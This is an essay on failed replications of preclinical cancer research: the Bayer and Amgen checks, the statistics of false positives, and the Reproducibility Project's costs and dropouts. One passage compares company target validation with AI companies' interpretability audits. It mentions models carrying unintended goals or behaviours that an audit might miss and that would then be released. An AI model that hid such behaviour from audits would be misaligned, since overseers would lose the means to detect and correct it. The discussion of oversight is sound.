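# Irreproducible preclinical cancer research, the drug companies that checked it, and what their record suggests about interpretability work inside AI companies

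## How a laboratory finding becomes a drug project, and why companies check it first

Preclinical cancer research is laboratory work on molecules, cells and animals, done before a treatment is tried in people. Much of it takes place in universities, and drug companies read the published results for ideas for new drugs. In 2011 and 2012, scientists at two of those companies, Bayer in Germany and Amgen in the United States, reported that they had failed to confirm most of the published findings they had checked. Other researchers then set up the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology to repeat experiments from a sample of high-impact papers and publish everything they did.

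Scientists in every field make mistakes, and other scientists usually correct them eventually. Drug development is unusual because a company can spend so much money before it discovers the mistake.

### The paper

Suppose a university team publishes evidence that a protein, Q, keeps tumours growing. Its experiment starts with a cell line, a population of cells (often from a single patient's tumour) that keeps dividing indefinitely in the laboratory. The team switches off the gene for Q in some of the cells and confirms that the protein is gone with a Western blot, which separates the proteins in a sample by size and marks one of them with an antibody. The marked protein appears as a band, which is darker when there is more of it. The team then injects eight mice with cells that make Q and eight with cells that don't. The mice have weakened immune systems, because healthy mice would reject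 the human cells. A human tumour growing in a mouse is called a xenograft.

A few weeks later, the tumours with Q average 600 cubic millimetres and those without it average 350. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the team used randomization and blinding. Randomization means assigning mice to groups by chance, so that the frailer ones are less likely to end up mostly in one group. Blinding means that the person measuring the tumours doesn't know which group a mouse belongs to, and so can't skew the measurements towards the hoped-for result, even by accident.

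It also depends on the statistics. If tumours within each group typically differ from their average by about 200 cubic millimetres (the standard deviation), dividing the gap of 250 by this spread gives an effect size of 1.25. The p-value is about 0.03, meaning that if Q made no difference, about 3 in 100 such experiments would still show a gap at least this large. By convention, researchers call a result with a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is wrong.

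Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, as Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) did in the Reproducibility Project, whose difficulties they describe in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. To reach 80% for an effect of 1.25, a second team would need about a dozen mice in each group. But small experiments tend to overstate effects, because those that find a large gap by luck are more likely to pass the 0.05 threshold and be published. If the true effect of removing Q were half the published one, the second team would need about forty mice per group, and with only a dozen it would miss a real effect roughly seven times in ten.

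### From the paper to the clinic

When a drug company's scientists read the paper and like it, they normally carry out target validation before the company pays for a full programme. They run their own experiments to check that acting on Q affects the disease. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual tools. The scientists can breed mice that lack the gene, silence the gene with small interfering RNA (short strands that make a cell destroy the message it would use to build the protein), or block the protein with an antibody. Antibodies can't enter cells, so they mostly work only on proteins on the cell surface or outside the cell. The other methods have weaknesses too. A mouse that has lacked a gene since conception may have compensated for the loss, for example, and interfering RNA is hard to deliver to the right cells. Hughes and colleagues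 therefore put more trust in a target when several methods give the same result.

If Q passes, the company looks for a molecule that acts on it. In a typical industry project, robots and technicians screen from 200,000 to more than a million compounds. Chemists then make and test hundreds of variants of the promising ones, looking for versions that are more potent, more selective and easier for the body to absorb, until one or two candidates remain. Perhaps one small-molecule project in ten gets that far.

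The compound screen is a poor test of the original paper because it measures only whether a compound acts on Q. A good screen will find compounds that do, whether or not Q has anything to do with cancer. Animal tests of the candidate are more likely to catch a mistake, but a company that uses the same cell line and the same kind of xenograft as the university team may repeat an encouraging result that holds only under those conditions.

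Then come trials in people. Phase 1 is mainly about safety and dose, phase 2 gives the first real look at whether the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in larger groups, usually against an existing treatment. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated what each stage costs, using contracts that companies had negotiated for trials between 2000 and 2018. These are their averages for a cancer drug, in 2018 dollars, with a running total added:

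| Stage | Length in months | Patients per trial | Cash cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31 | none | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Phase 1 | 32 | 58 | $8.1 million | $15.1 million |
| Phase 2 | 40 | 137 | $14.5 million | $29.6 million |
| Phase 3 | 58 | 293 | $37.7 million | $67.3 million |
| Regulatory review | 10 | none | $2.6 million | $69.9 million |

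The whole path takes about eleven years, less than the column's total of fourteen, because the stages overlap. The laboratory figure is the least reliable in the table. Data on what companies spend on individual candidates before trials are not available, so Sertkaya and colleagues extrapolated from a ratio in an earlier study. Their trial costs may be too low. Across all diseases, their average for the three phases is about a third of the most widely cited estimate, which is based on companies' self-reported figures.

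If the paper on Q was wrong and nobody checked, the company would probably find out in phase 2, when the drug failed to help patients. By then it would have spent about $30 million and seven and a half years. It would be worse if an ambiguous phase 2 result led the company into phase 3, which costs more than everything before it combined.

Companies have to recover the cost of failed projects from the drugs that succeed. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cash cost of one successful cancer drug, including studies after approval, at $85 million. Including failures raises that to $596 million, and including the return the money could have earned elsewhere raises it to $1.2 billion, with a margin of error from $0.6 billion to $2.4 billion. For drugs in general, the Congressional Budget Office's 2021 report *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* gives a range from under $1 billion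 to over $2 billion.

Laboratory work makes up 8% of the cash cost of a successful cancer drug, but 41% of the cost once failures and the cost of capital are included. The share rises because a company pays for many candidates at that stage and waits longest to recover the money, so even a false finding that it abandons in the laboratory costs it something.

### Why it pays to check early

A company doesn't commit to the whole path at once. Adams (2025), in *CBO’s Model of Drug Development*, sets out the decision as a simple rule that the company applies again before each phase. It enters phase 3 if

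p₃ × R > C₃

where p₃ is the chance that phase 3 succeeds, R is the revenue the company expects from the drug, and C₃ is the cost of the phase. One step earlier, it enters phase 2 if

p₂ × E[max(p₃R − C₃, 0)] > C₂

The part in square brackets is what the company expects to gain from having the option to run phase 3. It can't be negative, because the company can always choose not to run it.

Adams's model takes the laboratory stage as given, but the same reasoning applies to it. If Q has nothing to do with cancer, the true chance of success is close to zero. The company doesn't know that, so it puts an ordinary-looking estimate into the rule and continues the project. Target validation is a way to improve that estimate before spending heavily.

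Suppose a company has ten cancer projects that would each cost $29.6 million by the end of phase 2. Half of them rest on wrong findings, and a $1 million check on each project would catch every wrong one. Checking all ten would cut the company's spending from $296 million to $158 million, of which $10 million pays for the checks and $148 million for the five sound projects. No real check is this good. Some wrong findings will pass, and if the company's scientists wrongly reject a true one, the company loses a possible drug and will probably never know.

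Checking early also helps a company avoid a public failure. Hughes and colleagues point out that by the time a drug is in trials, the public knows about the project, and ending it can hurt confidence in the company and its share price. A company can stop a validation experiment without that publicity.

### What counts as repeating a result

People use "reproducible" for several different things. Errington and colleagues separate three of them, and the rest of this account follows their usage:

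- Reproducibility: someone runs the same analysis on the same data and gets the same result. For Q, that means taking the sixteen tumour measurements and arriving at the same p-value.
- Robustness: the result holds under another reasonable analysis of the same data, such as comparing how fast the tumours grew instead of how large they ended up.
- Replicability: the result appears again in new data, which here means new mice.

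The Bayer and Amgen reports are mostly about replicability, although the drug industry's habit is to say "reproducibility" for that as well.

New data can come from two kinds of experiment. In a direct replication, scientists follow the original procedure as closely as they can, using the same cell line, mouse strain and dose. They can also test the same claim in another model, such as a cell line from a different patient or mice that develop their own tumours. If a well-powered direct replication fails, either the original result was a fluke or it depended on some condition that nobody wrote down. If the direct replication works but the test in another model fails, the university team may have been right about its own mice and wrong only to suggest that the effect was general.

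This distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how much of the published literature is wrong, but less to a company deciding whether to spend money on Q. Patients' tumours differ from one another far more than the cells in a single cell line do, so an effect that appears in only one cell line is a poor basis for a drug. A company can therefore have good reason to drop a project without having shown that the paper behind it was false.

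### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. The base rate is how often the outcome of interest occurred in that set. The choice of class can determine the estimate before anyone has looked at the new case.

Estimates of the chance that the Q project ends in an approved drug depend on which drugs are counted and from what stage. For candidates at the laboratory stage, Sertkaya and colleagues put the chance at 8.5% overall, 4.1% for cancer drugs and 17.8% for drugs for blood disorders. If Q matters in leukaemia, it could reasonably be placed in either of the last two classes, though the rate for one is more than four times the rate for the other. The Congressional Budget Office counts from a drug's first trial in people and gets about 12%. Hughes and colleagues count from the start of a small-molecule project.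 They estimate that one project in ten yields a candidate and one candidate in ten reaches the market, which makes 1%. None of these figures is wrong, but because they measure different things, someone who wanted to encourage or discourage investment in Q could choose the one that suited their case.

Base rates also explain why a p-value below 0.05 is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a field tests 100 ideas, of which 10 are right, with experiments that have 80% power. Scientists will detect 8 of the right ideas. They will also get a significant result by chance for 4 or 5 of the 90 wrong ones, so more than a third of the apparent discoveries will be false. If 50 of the 100 ideas had been right, only about 6% of the discoveries from the same experiments would be false. Any single figure for how much of cancer biology replicates needs the same caution, because the base rate may differ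 between findings that a company hoped to build on, the most cited papers of a given year, and the literature as a whole.

### The comparison with AI companies

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Auditors can use interpretability tools in an alignment audit, which investigates whether an AI model has goals or behaviours that its developer did not intend. Some AI companies have their own interpretability teams and expect them to produce audits that work. A drug company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a target needs the target to be real, so it has reason to test claims that the university team, its reviewers and its readers had accepted. Similarly, an AI company that relies on an audit before releasing a model needs the audit to be right, because any behaviour it misses will be released with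 the model. Commercial need seems to have sorted good drug targets from bad, and it might do the same for interpretability methods if the two kinds of company are similar enough, which is open to argument.

How much did the drug companies' need for results that work help correct the science, beyond saving the companies money? And how much can we learn from that about AI companies that need audits that work?

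## What Bayer and Amgen reported from their own laboratories

Before any drug company published figures, biotechnology investors had a rule of thumb that an industrial laboratory repeating academic studies, even those from the best journals, would fail to reach the same conclusions at least half the time. Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist at Atlas Venture, described the rule in *Academic bias & biotech failures* (2011), on his blog LifeSciVC. He gave the example of a start-up that spent about $5 million trying to build on its academic founder's discovery before it closed. Its scientists could never repeat the founder's data, and the university laboratory's notebooks showed that the team there had ignored its negative results.

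Booth based the 50% on the experience of dozens of industry scientists who had retested academic findings, but he gave no count. People may remember expensive disappointments better than routine successes, so the real figure could have been quite different. In LifeSciVC's *Twenty Years In Early Stage Biotech VC (Part 1)* (2025), he still called irreproducible science endemic and wrote that he had closed several young companies because they couldn't replicate the academic finding behind them.

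### Bayer's 67 projects

Later in 2011, Khusru Asadullah, Bayer's head of target discovery, and two colleagues published the results of a questionnaire they had sent to the company's target-discovery scientists. They had asked which published data each project relied on, what Bayer's own experiments had found, which models the scientists had used and what became of the project. Twenty-three laboratory heads replied. Their answers covered 67 projects from the previous four years, 47 of them in cancer and the rest in women's health and cardiovascular disease.

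Bayer's data agreed completely with the published data in about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, disagreement between the two considerably delayed the project or, in most cases, ended it. Marginal Revolution's *How good is published academic research?* quotes a news report that counts 14 projects in full agreement, 43 highly inconsistent and 10 in between. In some of those 10, Bayer had reproduced most or part of the published data. In others, there was little to reproduce because the project had relied almost entirely on the company's own results.

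Many of Bayer's failures seem to have been failures of direct replication, though the numbers were small. Companies often adapt a published procedure to the cell lines and tests they already use, and a real effect could disappear as a result. If that were the main problem, exact copies should have worked much more often than adaptations, but Bayer's scientists didn't see this. Results that failed did so even when the scientists copied the published procedure exactly, and results that held up also did so in other models.

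The laboratories had also tried for a long time before giving up. A validation project lasted six to twelve months on average, and some required the equivalent of three or four full-time employees throughout. At the upper end, that is four years of one person's work to check the basis for a single project.

The Bayer scientists also found no significant correlation between whether a result held up and the prestige of the journal, the number of papers on the target, or the number of independent groups that had written them. The last of these is the most surprising, because several teams publishing the same result would normally count as replication. Publication bias could explain this. The scientists suspected that journals prefer positive results and may resist data that contradict an accepted view, so a target could collect supporting papers from several groups while other groups' failures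 stayed unpublished. With only 67 projects, though, the scientists could easily have missed a modest correlation.

The survey has weaknesses. The laboratory heads compared other people's results with their own after the fact, and each decided what counted as agreement. Asadullah and his colleagues acknowledged that Bayer's experiments, rather than the published ones, could have been wrong. They cited a laboratory that ran the same kind of large gene-silencing screen twice, five months apart, with the same people and tools. Agreement between the two screens ranged from 32% to 99%, depending on how the researchers analysed them. But Bayer had started these projects hoping that they would lead to drugs, so its scientists had no obvious motive to find failures.

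### Amgen's 53 papers

In March 2012, *Nature* published *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* by C. Glenn Begley, who had run cancer research at Amgen for a decade, and Lee Ellis, a cancer surgeon at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. They reported that, over about ten years, Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm published findings before pursuing research that depended on them. The scientists confirmed the findings of 6 (11%) of the 53 papers they considered landmark studies.

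Amgen had deliberately chosen papers that described something completely new, such as a new way to attack cancers or a different use for an existing treatment. Its scientists expected some of them to be wrong. Begley and Ellis were still shocked by how few could be confirmed.

When Amgen could not reproduce a result, it tried to contact the paper's authors. The two sides discussed the discrepancy, exchanged reagents (antibodies and other experimental materials) and repeated experiments under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. This gave the original results a better chance of being reproduced than a single attempt without the authors' help would have. Fox News reported in 2012 that about 100 Amgen scientists worked on the replications.

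But Amgen also held findings to a stricter standard than the original researchers had, testing claims in additional models. *Research standards, reproducibility and disclosure* (2013), a blog post about the affair, quotes Begley and Ellis's definition of a "non-reproduced" finding as one that wasn't robust enough to drive a drug-development programme. The 47 failures could therefore include findings that would have passed a direct replication.

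*The Industry Experience Attempting to Validate Published Data*, a set of slides from a later talk (Begley, 2014), confirms that the 47 papers failed for different reasons. In some cases the original investigators couldn't repeat their own result in their own laboratory with their own reagents. In others Amgen reproduced the specific data but found that the effect wasn't general. Other papers reported a single experiment that didn't represent the rest of the data. Begley didn't say how many papers fell into each group. If the original investigators failed in forty cases, the literature Amgen relied on was in terrible condition, whereas forty real but narrow findings would have been poor starting points for a drug but not false.

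Begley and Ellis described what separated the six successes from the rest. In the six, the researchers had paid close attention to controls (comparison samples that show whether a test is working), reagents, their own possible bias and describing the complete data set. In the failures, the people analysing the data often worked without blinding. Investigators frequently presented a single experiment, such as one Western blot, and sometimes said they had picked experiments that supported their hypothesis. These differences are plausible, but Begley and Ellis gave no counts for them, and people who already know which papers failed may find carelessness more easily in those papers.

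Begley gave Fox News an example of how authors select results. Over breakfast at a conference, he told the lead scientist of one study that Amgen had repeated its experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The scientist replied that his team had tried it six times, got the result once, and published that one because it made the best story.

Begley and Ellis wrote that some of the papers Amgen couldn't confirm had produced whole fields, with hundreds of later publications that extended the original claim without testing it, and that some had led to clinical trials. Amgen's checks protected its own budget but did nothing for the patients in those trials or for other laboratories still working from the same papers.

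### Common misreadings

Later writers have often misstated what the companies counted. *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* reports Bayer's 67 projects as 67 academic papers, but a project could rely on several papers, and some of Bayer's relied on hardly any. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, wrongly describe both companies as repeating animal experiments submitted in support of clinical development. The companies tested findings from published research, and Bayer used cells as well as animals. Even the article that announced the Reproducibility Project, *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (2014), gives the two companies' success rates in the wrong order.

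Begley and Ellis restated Bayer's result inaccurately. They wrote that Bayer could validate only about 25% of published studies to the point where projects could continue. Bayer's figure was for projects in which the published data agreed completely with its own, which is a stricter test. At most 43 of the 67 projects ended because of inconsistencies, so at least 24, or 36%, did not. The share that could continue was probably higher, since the Bayer scientists wrote that some inconsistencies had only caused delays. Begley and Ellis also warned that some of Bayer's cancer studies might be among Amgen's 53, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

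Neither company alleged fraud, and treating their results as evidence of it is a more serious mistake. Prescrire International's *Research scientists* (2013), an editorial in a journal about medicines, presented Amgen's replications under the words "Widespread fraud". Asadullah and his colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, none of the studies behind their projects had been retracted or suspected of being flawed. Begley and Ellis called the investigators competent and well-meaning, and in 2014 Begley blamed laziness, sloppiness, exaggeration and desperation. Publishing the one success out of six attempts may seem worse than sloppiness, but it isn't the same as inventing data, and it can happen in a laboratory where everyone believes the hypothesis.

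### How much of this could be honest error?

Fifty-three papers are a small sample. Suppose they were a random draw from a large pool of similar papers, and that Amgen could have confirmed a fraction q of the pool. By the usual 95% standard, a value of q is compatible with Amgen's result if

|6/53 − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/53)

Amgen's results are consistent with a true replication rate of about 5% to 23%, and Bayer's 14 projects out of 67 with a rate of 13% to 32%. A gap as large as the one between the two companies would arise by chance about one time in six, so chance may be the only reason Amgen did worse. These ranges account only for chance, however. Amgen picked its papers for novelty, so they aren't a representative sample of cancer research, and no calculation can correct for that.

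The choice of novel papers also matters because the base rate of true claims among surprising ideas is probably low. Imagine that scientists test 1,000 such claims, of which one in fifty, or 20, is true. If their experiments have 50% power, they will detect 10 of the true claims. If the false-positive rate is 5%, they will also get positive results for 49 of the 980 false ones. Only 10 of the 59 positive findings, or 17%, are then true, although everyone has behaved properly. In general,

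share of positive findings that are true = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of tested claims that are true, P is the power and α is the false-positive rate. The answer depends heavily on all three:

| Claims that are true | Power | False-positive rate | Positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 1 in 50 | 80% | 5% | 25% |
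| 1 in 50 | 50% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 5% | 91% |

The 17% is well within Amgen's range of 5% to 23%. A critic could therefore argue that Begley and Ellis had shown only that new discoveries are hard to make. David Gorski, a surgeon and cancer researcher, made a version of this argument in 2012 at Science-Based Medicine. He wrote that the most prestigious journals look for results that challenge what scientists already believe, so the work they publish is almost by definition the most tentative. He thought it strange that Begley and Ellis were amazed when much of it turned out to be wrong. He also thought the companies were partly to blame, because they rushed to use new findings before other laboratories had tested them.

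This defence assumes that a landmark paper depends on one test, which it isn't supposed to do. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are true, and that each claim must pass two independent experiments before anyone publishes it, each with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Five of the true claims would pass both, along with two or three of the 980 false ones, so about 67% of the published findings would be true. Honest error can therefore account for Amgen's result only if the crucial claims rested on a single experiment, or on several that shared a fault such as a bad antibody. Begley and Ellis complained about single Western blots, which suggests that this was often the case.

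Selective publication makes positive findings much less reliable. If a team tries an experiment six times and reports only the best attempt, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to 26%, and the share of positive findings that are true falls from 17% to 7%. This can happen without anyone fabricating anything, and a reader of the paper would have no way of knowing it had happened.

Kane and Kimmelman run the calculation in the other direction, starting from a replication rate to work out how much publication should have raised confidence in a claim. Their method also works for Amgen's figure if we generously assume that Amgen confirmed all the true findings and no false ones. The odds that a published finding was true were then 6 to 47. If one novel claim in ten is true to begin with, the starting odds were 1 to 9, so publication improved them by a factor of only 1.15 and was almost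 no evidence that a claim was true. If one in fifty is true, the starting odds were 1 to 49 and the factor is about 6, which Kane and Kimmelman would class as moderate evidence. Nobody knows the real base rate, so the 11% is compatible with a publication system that barely separates true claims from false ones, or with one that separates them fairly well when true claims are rare.

### Why nobody could check the reports

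Neither report could itself be replicated, because neither company identified the papers it had checked, explained in any detail how it had repeated the experiments, or released its data. Kane and Kimmelman point out that scientists had cited the two articles more than 4,000 times by 2021, although neither article formally defines reproducibility.

About a month after the article by Begley and Ellis appeared, *Nature* added a note that Amgen's data would remain private because its scientists had, in some cases, signed non-disclosure agreements to get more data and materials from the original authors. Fox News reported that some of these agreements barred Amgen from disclosing results that contradicted the published ones. Begley's 2014 slides suggest that investigators often asked for such agreements before sending reagents and before letting Amgen's scientists into their laboratories.

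This explains only some of the silence. Gorski asked why Begley and Ellis hadn't at least named the papers that no agreement covered, and wondered whether they or the journal feared a lawsuit. He also objected to Amgen signing the agreements at all. Under them, Amgen found out whether to spend its money and the original researchers kept their reputations, but nobody else relying on the same paper learned the result. Amgen did release three failed replications in 2016, but they concerned work outside cancer, and the 53 papers remain unnamed.

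Bayer's scientists offered to share their questionnaire but not the answers, and gave no reason. Errington and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), attribute the lack of detail from both companies to proprietary concerns. They add that without this detail, other researchers cannot work out why the replications failed or criticize the basis of the claims.

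A replication can fail even when the original result is right. The original authors' most common response to Amgen was that its scientists hadn't done the experiment properly, and they may sometimes have been right. Gorski recalled that several laboratories, including his own, struggled in the late 1990s to reproduce Judah Folkman's work on drugs that block the growth of a tumour's blood vessels. Folkman supplied materials and advice to anyone who asked, and sent one of his researchers to help. Part of the problem in Gorski's laboratory was that the protein fragment it used was easily damaged. Amgen's exchanges with authors should have caught some mistakes like this, but without a record of those exchanges, outsiders can't tell how many remained.

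Begley's later defence was, in effect, that readers don't need the list. In 2013 he published six "red flags" for suspect work in *Nature*, and in January 2014 he presented them to the US president's science advisers. The slides put them as questions, and give his answers for high-profile studies:

- Did the investigators use blinding? Almost never.
- Did they show all the results? Typically not. They chose "representative" images, or showed only a slice of a Western blot.
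- Did they repeat the experiments? Often not.
- Did they show positive and negative controls? Typically not.
- Did they check that their reagents worked as intended? Frequently not.
- Did they use appropriate statistical tests? Typically not.

Begley illustrated them with figures from well-known journals. One showed the survival of two groups of mice, four in one and five in the other. According to the graph, two and a half mice had died. He asked whether the paper's ten co-authors, its reviewers or its editors had read it.

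The examples are good evidence that leading journals published careless work, and anyone can look for the same faults in other papers. They're much weaker evidence that these faults explain Amgen's results. To show that, someone who didn't know the outcomes would have to score all 53 papers on the six questions, then compare the 6 successes with the 47 failures. If most of the successful papers also lacked blinding, for example, a lack of blinding would be a poor warning sign. Only people with the list of papers could make this comparison, and Begley's slides don't include one.

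Surveys of scientists don't fill the gap. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* (2019) cites one from MD Anderson, Ellis's institution, in which about half of the respondents had failed to reproduce published data at least once. This result doesn't support Booth's rule, because it measures how many scientists have ever had a failure, not how many findings fail. If each person had tried to reproduce ten findings, a failure rate of only 7% per attempt would give half of them at least one failure.

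The companies' figures are informative because they come from long and expensive attempts by people who wanted the findings to be true. They show that two large companies often couldn't use published research as the starting point for a drug, but not how much of the literature is false, partly because nobody knows how typical Bayer and Amgen were. Asadullah and his colleagues did their survey because they were already disappointed with their validation projects. A company whose checks usually succeeded would have had less reason to write an article about it, and a good commercial reason not to tell competitors which targets were sound.

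## The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, and why most of its experiments were never finished

Bayer and Amgen never named the papers they had checked, so anyone who wanted a public estimate of how often cancer findings replicate had to start again. In 2013 two organizations did: the Center for Open Science, a Virginia non-profit that promotes transparent research, and Science Exchange, a Californian company that runs an online marketplace for laboratory services. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, paid for the project, and the journal *eLife* agreed to publish it. The team chose 193 experiments to repeat from 53 papers. By 2021 it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

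Unlike Bayer and Amgen, the team had no drug programme that depended on the findings, but it did have other interests. Two of the five people who wrote the project's account of its difficulties worked for and owned shares in Science Exchange, whose network supplied the laboratories. The other three worked for the Center for Open Science, whose mission would seem more urgent if many replications failed. The project's main protection against bias was to commit publicly to its methods before anyone knew the results.

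### Choosing the papers

The team searched two databases for the most cited cancer papers of 2010, 2011 and 2012, which gave it between 438 and 501 papers for each year. According to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, the project's design paper, the team divided each paper's citations by the highest count in the data set, did the same for a measure of online readership and attention, and ranked the papers by the sum. It then worked down the list for each year, skipping clinical trials, reviews, sequencing studies and anything that needed samples or equipment that would be hard to obtain.

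This produced 50 papers. The team soon found that it could not attempt three of them, in one case because it asked for a special strain of mouse and never received it. It replaced those three, bringing the total to 53, but then stopped replacing papers because such problems were so common. Journals in the *Nature* family had published 35 of the 53, and those in the *Cell* family 11. The team picked the experiments that mattered most to each paper's main conclusions, between three and four per paper on average. The sample therefore represents the most influential laboratory work of those years, excluding the kinds that looked hardest to repeat.

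### How the Registered Reports worked

A Registered Report is a study whose protocol and analysis plan a journal reviews and accepts before anyone collects data, so that publication doesn't depend on the result. For each paper, the procedure went like this:

1. Volunteers, mostly postdoctoral researchers, helped to extract the methods from the paper and draft a protocol.
2. The team sent the draft to the original authors with questions, and asked for their data and any materials it couldn't buy.
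3. Laboratories in the Science Exchange network commented on the protocol and quoted a price. Of the 48 that took part, 26 were contract research companies and 22 were shared facilities at academic institutions.
4. *eLife* sent the plan to reviewers, including a statistician, and invited at least one of the original authors to take part. The reviewers asked for changes to every plan.
5. *eLife* published the accepted plan, and the laboratories began work.
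6. The team wrote up the results as a second paper, called a Replication Study. *eLife* asked the reviewers to check that the team had followed the plan, and not to consider whether the replication had succeeded.

To reach 80% power, the plans often needed more animals than the original experiments had used: 30 on average, compared with 24.

### Most of the losses came before any laboratory work

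| Stage | Experiments | Papers | Why experiments dropped out before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 193 | 53 | |
| Submitted to *eLife* | 97 | 32 | Missing details or materials, delays, rising costs |
| Accepted by *eLife* | 87 | 29 | *eLife* rejected two plans, and the team gave up on one because of the cost of revisions |
| Started | 76 | 29 | Delays and rising costs across the project |
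| Completed | 50 | 23 | Technical failures, cells and animals that behaved unexpectedly, rising costs |

Of the 143 experiments the team never completed, 106 had dropped out before *eLife* accepted a plan for them. The largest loss was 83 experiments the team abandoned after corresponding with the original authors. Some had become impractical. Others were still feasible, but the team gave them up to save money for experiments that were further along.

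One problem was that the papers left out numbers the team needed. In the protein Q example, a second team would need about one dozen mice per group if the standard deviation was 200 cubic millimetres, and about two dozen if it was 300. A reader can't calculate this from a paper that prints only the averages or a picture of one typical mouse. Errington and colleagues found the necessary data in public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. They asked the authors and received raw data for 31 more and summary data for 27. They got nothing for the remaining 131, or 68%, and had to estimate, for example by measuring the bars in published graphs.

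The written methods were incomplete too. The team couldn't design a full protocol for any experiment from the paper alone. In the better cases, the paper lacked details such as a reagent's catalogue number or how densely the cells were growing. In one of the worst, it omitted the number of cells injected into each mouse and the days on which the researchers took measurements.

That made the project dependent on the original authors. The team rated them very or extremely helpful for 41% of experiments, and not at all helpful for 32%. The 32% includes experiments from 6 of the 53 papers whose authors never answered, and others whose authors replied that they saw little value in replication and declined to assist. Authors tended to help less when the team asked for more, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). These ratings are the team's own judgements, so they are less reliable than the counts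 of missing data.

Good cooperation made a large difference. For a study of how the tissue around a tumour helps it spread, the authors identified the exact mouse strains, sent their cells, raw data and a detailed protocol, and shared a test they had left out of their paper because the journal limited supplementary figures.

Even authors who were willing to help could fail to deliver. A 2010 paper in *Nature* reported that *PTENP1*, a defunct copy of the tumour-suppressing gene *PTEN*, influences how much PTEN protein a cell makes. To repeat the work, the team needed one of the authors' plasmids, a small ring of DNA that carries a chosen sequence into cells. The authors agreed to share it, but the institutions first had to sign a material transfer agreement, a contract governing what the recipient may do with the material. More than a year later they still hadn't finalized it. The team gave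 up and built the plasmid itself, which took more time and money, then deposited it with Addgene, a plasmid repository, so that other laboratories could order it. The team completed 5 of the 11 experiments it had selected from the paper.

Errington and colleagues counted this plasmid as offered but not shared. They found that authors were willing to share key materials for 94 of the 136 experiments for which the team requested them. That figure includes offers like this one, so it overstates how often materials arrived.

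### What went wrong in the laboratory

An accepted plan did not guarantee that an experiment would run. Laboratories began 76 of the 87 accepted experiments, and Errington and colleagues report that 51 of those 76 (67%) needed changes to their peer-reviewed protocols once work had started. Those 51 are 59% of all accepted experiments. They include both serious and trivial problems. Eighteen needed few changes, and in the mildest cases a laboratory might only have to adjust the concentration of an antibody.

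Their summary adds that "just 41% of those modifications could be implemented", which makes the outcome sound worse than it was. The 41% counts only the 21 experiments in which the team made all the necessary changes. The team made some of the changes in another 18 and none in 12.

Even drastic changes sometimes worked. In one experiment, researchers tested a drug in mice injected with cancer cells they had engineered to glow, so they could follow the disease from outside the body. They planned to begin treatment when the glow reached a set level, but the mice became ill without any detectable glow. The researchers then picked the brightest cells, ran a pilot study to work out a new timetable, and finished the experiment.

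The team also published its unfinished replications. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) covers the 11 papers for which the team never submitted a full Replication Study. Four of these attempts produced no results, and two produced only preliminary data. For the other five, the team completed some of the experiments.

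One of the two with preliminary data concerned lung cancer cells that survive treatment with the drug erlotinib. In the original study, about 0.3% of the cells survived nine days at a high dose. When the replicating laboratory used the same dose, about 6% survived, and even at ten times the dose about 1% did. The laboratory confirmed that its cells had the mutation that makes them sensitive to erlotinib, but they may still have differed from the original cells, or the drug may have been less potent. The team had to decide whether a faithful replication should use the original dose or a higher one that matched the original effect. It stopped there and spent its money on other experiments, so it never tested the paper's main claim about how the surviving cells stay alive.

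Errington and colleagues suggest three explanations for why cells or animals might not behave as a paper describes. The original result may have come from a flaw that nobody noticed. The replication may have differed from the original procedure, either because the replicating laboratory unknowingly changed something or because the original paper left out an important step. Or the effect may depend on a condition that none of the scientists knew about. An abandoned experiment rarely gives enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

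### Time and money

Replicating a paper took an average of 197 weeks, or nearly four years. The experiments took 90 of those, and most of the rest went on planning, writing and peer review. The total adds up the averages for six phases, and fewer papers reached the later ones, so it describes a typical path better than any particular group of papers. Bayer's validation projects were much shorter, but its scientists could adapt a procedure when it suited them and didn't need peer review for each plan.

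The team had budgeted $25,000 per paper. Errington and colleagues put the actual average at $52,574 and the total at $1,524,640, excluding project management and donated materials. In one passage they call the average a cost per experiment, but it equals the total divided by 29, the number of papers with accepted plans. The cost per completed experiment was about $30,500.

As costs rose, the team cut its list of papers. The cuts began in 2015, according to Kwon's *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers*. Grens's *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* reported that one cut left 37 papers, when each study was costing about $40,000. By mid-2018 the target was 18.

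These sums would be small for a drug company. The project's whole laboratory bill was less than a quarter of the $7.0 million cited earlier as the estimated cost of laboratory and animal work on one cancer drug. A company with tens of millions of dollars at stake on a single finding can afford to keep working on a difficult experiment, but the project had dozens of findings to test and no particular reason to use up its budget on any one of them.

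### What the missing experiments do to the findings

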